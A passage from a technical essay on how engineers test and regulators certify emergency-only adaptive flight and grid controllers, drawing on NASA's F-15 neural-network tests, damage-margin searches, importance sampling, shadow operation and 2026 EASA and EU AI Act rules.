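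The bias also affects comparisons with learned controllers. If researchers replayed only these four failures, almost any alternative would look good, because the existing automation failed in all of them. Researchers would also need to test the learned controller on the many events that the existing automation handled well, since the learned controller might fail in some of those. For those tests, operators would have to keep records of every activation, including those nobody had reason to investigate.

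## Testing and certifying for states that cannot be reproduced

Engineers can replay the loss of the X-15 because they know how it happened, but to approve a new emergency controller they need evidence about emergencies that have not happened. They can gather it by injecting faults, connecting the real computer to a simulated plant, searching automatically for failures, deliberately sampling rare cases, or running the new system alongside the normal controller without letting it act.

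### Injected faults and real computers

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and watch the response. For operator loss, this comes close to the real emergency, because a test pilot can let go of the controls while the aircraft, weather and runway are all real. The test mainly leaves out what people might do in an emergency, such as a passenger pressing the wrong button or the pilot regaining consciousness during the descent.

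When testing for changes in the controlled system itself, engineers can inject only failures they have thought of, and usually in a milder form. For example, the flight computer could free the F-15's frozen stabilator at any moment, which it could not do if real damage had jammed it.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the actual emergency computer to a simulation of everything around it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how NASA did this for the F-15's neural networks. The designers supplied a test case with known inputs and expected outputs. Engineers ran it in the original design software, then in the C code generated from the design, and finally on the flight computer, connected to a PC that imitated the aircraft's data links. The flight computer's results never exactly matched those from the design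 software, because the links carried 16-bit numbers and the design used 64-bit ones, so the engineers had to decide how large a difference to accept.

Such tests catch late signals, rounding errors and faulty code, which are dangerous in any emergency. After operator loss, the simulated aircraft closely matches the real one, so a successful landing in the test is strong evidence that the system can land the real aircraft. After plant change, the test can show that the computer does what its designers intended, but that behavior may not suit the damaged aircraft.

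### How NASA approved the F-15's network

The project's own staff tested the F-15 software. They wrote a scripted test for each requirement, and the test conductor and a witness judged whether the software passed. If it failed, they recorded the fault as one that needed fixing, a minor limitation, or avoidable by a procedure. Some minor faults stayed in the software because removing them would have required a new build. Leaving them in is reasonable for an experiment with well-briefed test pilots, but an airline crew in an emergency is unlikely to remember a workaround.

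The team worried most about a hardover, in which the network suddenly drives a control surface a long way and holds it there. When they simulated a nose-up hardover, the first safety monitor disconnected the network at 6g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted. The floating limiter, which the team added because of these results, kept the peak to about 2.3g.

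The team then simulated a hardover at every half-second of the planned manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run put more than 80 per cent of the design limit load on part of the structure, the team did not fly that test condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave acceptable loads. Without the limiter, the most severe canard hardover took the aircraft to 11g and put more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage, whereas the limiter kept the peak to about 2.5g.

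All this was good evidence that the network could do little harm, which was what NASA needed for a research flight, but much weaker evidence that it would help. The approval also depended on the aircraft's conventional control laws, which took over whenever the limiter or another monitor disconnected the network. An emergency-only controller has no such fallback. The network could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, so the tests did not include landing with it.

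The limiter also used information that a real emergency would not provide. It was very tight when the network was first switched on, loosened for three seconds after the injected failure, and then changed again. Larson and colleagues give separate settings for different types and sizes of failure, so the limiter had to be set for a particular failure even though the network did not need that information. With real damage, nobody could have selected the right settings in advance.

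In one flight, software froze the left stabilator of an intact aircraft at trim to imitate a failure. The team then fed the recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements into the simulator, which reproduced the aircraft's response very well. This supports using the simulator for a frozen stabilator, but it is little evidence of how accurate the simulator would be for a tail with a piece missing.

### Searching for the smallest damage

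The F-15 team chose its failures by hand. An automated search instead varies the size and timing of a fault, along with conditions such as the wind, and uses each result to look for a worse one. Any failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system, but finding none is weaker evidence because the search may have missed a small set of dangerous combinations.

NASA supported work on a more exact version of this idea. Matsutani (2010), in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety*, looked for the smallest damage that would make a simulated transport aircraft break a requirement. If p measures the damage and p₀ is its value for a healthy aircraft, the safety margin is

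min |p − p₀|, over all p that break at least one requirement

Matsutani compared a conventional controller with one that added an adaptive part. The aircraft had to have enough control authority for steady flight, stay below a load limit of 2.5g, remain stable, and follow commands without accumulating too much error.

| Damage | Conventional controller | With the adaptive part |
|---|---|---|
| Both elevators lose effectiveness | 33% | 42% |
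| Both ailerons lose effectiveness | 6.6% | 10% |
| One aileron loses effectiveness | 14% | 20% |
| One outboard engine loses effectiveness | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Left elevator locks in place | 1.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

The adaptive part increased the margin in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, which involved a delay in the control signals, it reduced the margin by about 14 per cent. AirSTAR's composite controller had a similar weakness.

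A loss of only 2.9 per cent from one engine was enough to make a controller fail, but the requirement it failed was accurate tracking, and neither controller could move the throttles. The aircraft might still have been able to land. For an emergency system, engineers would need to repeat the search with survival as the requirement, and the margins could be much larger.

These margins also cover only one kind of damage at a time, and Matsutani warns that a combination can make a controller fail at much lower levels of damage. For example, if a controller fails when the losses in the elevators and ailerons total more than 40 per cent, it can tolerate a 40 per cent loss in either one alone, but only 20 per cent in each if both are damaged equally. A search over both kinds of damage would find this, but each extra kind makes the search larger.

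For operator loss, the search can cover known ranges of weight, wind and runway length. For plant change, the search gives a useful margin for each kind of damage engineers included, but no information about other kinds.

Mathematical proof is one alternative to this searching. In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that the only way to verify neural networks that learn in flight is to run huge numbers of random simulations, whereas L1 control has a proven tolerance for delay. They developed L1, so they are not neutral, but a proof of this kind addresses the weakness that Matsutani found.

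However, they designed their controller to keep the aircraft within the range of angles for which good aerodynamic models exist. Outside that range, they write, nobody can guarantee that the aircraft is controllable. They conclude that the controller's actions in the first two or three seconds after something goes wrong are the key to safe flight. A trigger that waits for the pilot to fail could easily use up those seconds, so theirs is a better argument for a controller that is already running than for one with emergency-only authority.

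### Making rare cases common

Most runs in a random simulation test easy cases. Suppose 1 per cent of landings have a violent crosswind, and an emergency landing system fails in 20 per cent of those landings and never in the others. It then fails in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of all landings, or one in 500. Engineers who simulate 1,000 random landings would expect two failures, but about one time in seven they would see none.

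In importance sampling, engineers make the difficult cases more common and correct for this afterwards. They might simulate 500 landings with the crosswind and 500 without, and see about 100 failures. Because they made the wind 50 times as common as it really is, each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This gives 100/50 = 2 failures in 1,000, the same as before, but the typical error of the estimate falls from about 70 per cent to about 9 per cent.

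The calculation relies on knowing that 1 per cent of landings have such a crosswind. Weather records can supply this figure for operator loss. For plant change, the equivalent figure is the share of emergencies that involve severe tail damage. If engineers assume 1 per cent but the share is really 5 per cent, the failure chance is one in 100, five times the estimate. More simulations would make the wrong estimate look more precise, and any damage the engineers left out would add nothing to it.

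### Running silently

A silent system computes commands without executing them. Running one on the earlier fleet of 100 aircraft, which flies 300,000 hours a year, would test the trigger thoroughly. But if conventional control fails once in a million hours, the fleet would have a real emergency only about once every three years, and even then the recovery commands would have no effect.

For operator loss, engineers can also compare the silent landing commands with what the pilot did on each ordinary flight. This is informative but limited, because the system's mistakes never affect the flight. If the system would have turned slightly too late, the pilot's correct turn keeps the aircraft on course, and the system's next command starts from there.

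For emergencies that change the plant itself, even this comparison means very little, because a controller designed for damaged aircraft would be computing commands for a healthy one. Silent running could show that the trigger rarely mistakes turbulence for damage, but it would leave the recovery essentially untested.

European regulators may soon give some credit for this kind of evidence. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on draft European guidance, reports that the draft would let developers collect real-world data in "shadow operations".

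### Aviation rules in late 2026

The draft comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, whose rules for AI were still proposals in September 2026. EASA published the first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not cover.

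EASA (2026) classifies AI by how much people hand over to it. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information in the background, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 can act under human oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. A controller that helps a conscious pilot fly a damaged aircraft might count as Level 2, but one that takes over from an unconscious pilot would be Level 3.

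The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The flat-spin and Hürjet controllers rely on that method. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, but it is not binding.

The draft accepts that nobody can check everything a learning system might do. Developers must instead describe the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that its training data represent them. For operator loss, they can describe these conditions by altitude, weather and runway. For plant change, the description would have to include the damage, and nobody has a representative set of damaged aircraft to collect data from. This seems to me the hardest requirement in the guidance for a damage controller to meet.

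If a controller keeps learning in flight, its developer also cannot submit all of its training data beforehand. EASA notes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it, and for a network like the F-15's, some of that data would come from the emergency itself. The US regulator's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

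The main industry standard in preparation, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. Its drafts have focused on models that finish learning before they enter service. EASA's March 2024 guidance already looked to the committee's work for ways to show compliance. An adaptive flight controller would therefore probably need its own case, agreed with the regulator project by project.

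The first approvals will be for much simpler jobs. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) lists systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In June 2026, US and European regulators also announced regular reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

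### Grids and the EU AI Act

Grid regulators have no equivalent of EASA's programme. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, but it is only advisory. So are the technical reports that grid operators and engineers write through CIGRE, their international association. In continental Europe, the emergency code described earlier still requires load shedding at fixed frequencies, so a learned controller could only supplement the relays that do this.

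The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text says such components protect people or infrastructure but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An emergency-only controller fits this description well. A relay with a fixed threshold is not AI under the Act. A component used solely for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component, so a program that only isolates hacked computers may be exempt from the high-risk requirements.

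People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. This requirement is hard to apply to the Iberian blackout, which left operators about 90 seconds to act. They could have decided in advance whether to arm an automatic system, but would have had almost no time to review its actions. If the operators themselves are lost, there may be nobody to oversee the system.

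*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft has two options for oversight in aviation. A remote person could step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent automatic system could replace the human overseer. The remote person would need a working data link and enough time. The automatic overseer would need an accurate model of the aircraft, so it would have the same weakness as runtime assurance after damage.

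The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU Council gave the amended rules final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

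The amendments also took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes. A missing record would be a serious problem for any emergency system, because these systems act so rarely that investigators need to learn as much as possible from each case.

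### Does a rescue deserve an easier test?

Garmin persuaded regulators to relax Autoland's requirements by arguing that passengers without a pilot have little to lose. That argument holds for the recovery controller, which acts only after something has gone badly wrong, but not for the trigger, which runs on every normal flight and can endanger a safe aircraft.

Suppose a regulator allows false takeovers to cause one crash in a billion flight hours, and one false takeover in 100 ends in a crash. The trigger may then cause a false takeover only once in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 30 million hours of silent running without a false takeover, which the fleet of 100 aircraft would need a century to accumulate.

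Making takeovers easier to cancel would greatly reduce the flight hours needed to show that false takeovers are rare enough. If only one false takeover in 10,000 ended in a crash, the permitted rate of false takeovers would rise to one in 100,000 hours, and the fleet could demonstrate that in a year. But someone would also have to show that pilots cancel that reliably, which by the same rule would take 30,000 staged false takeovers without a crash, with pilots who did not know what was coming. Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS is a good reason to ask for such evidence.

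EASA's draft guidance allows a special board to lower an AI system's required assurance by one level if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This exclusion seems sensible, since a false takeover can bring down a healthy aircraft, but it means the reduction may not help much with flight controls. EASA maintains that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

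A regulator would also need to know how often people use the system outside its stated conditions, as the King Air crew did. Suppose an emergency system crashes in one landing in 100, a capable crew would crash in one in 1,000, and a plane with an unconscious pilot would always crash without the system. Each use in a genuine emergency then prevents 0.99 crashes on average, and each use by a capable crew causes 0.009. The system would prevent more crashes than it caused until capable crews used it about 110 times for every genuine emergency.

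So the overall case for approval can hold even if people often use the system outside the stated conditions. But the passengers of those capable crews would still face ten times the risk, which an average would not show. Regulators could require manufacturers to report every activation, including who was conscious and whether they could have flown the aircraft. They could then tighten the requirements if people began using the system for convenience.

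### Earning authority in routine use

The opposite view is that a system should earn emergency authority through routine use, much as AWS recommends using backups regularly. An autopilot that has made 100,000 ordinary landings has encountered many odd sensor readings and awkward runways, and its engineers have had time to fix what went wrong. Pilots would also know how it behaves. This argument is persuasive for operator loss, because the emergency landing is nearly the same as an ordinary one. But the system would first have to meet normal certification standards, and Garmin wanted to avoid that expense.

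Routine success may not transfer when the plant changes. None of those 100,000 landings would test whether the autopilot could land with a jammed elevator. The X-15's adaptive controller, for example, had worked well on many flights before the fatal one.

Routine use can make a controller worse in an emergency if engineers tune it to avoid annoying people on ordinary flights. The F-15 network's dead zones suited a healthy aircraft but kept the network from responding to the rocking after the stabilator froze. More healthy flights would only have increased the engineers' confidence in the dead zones.
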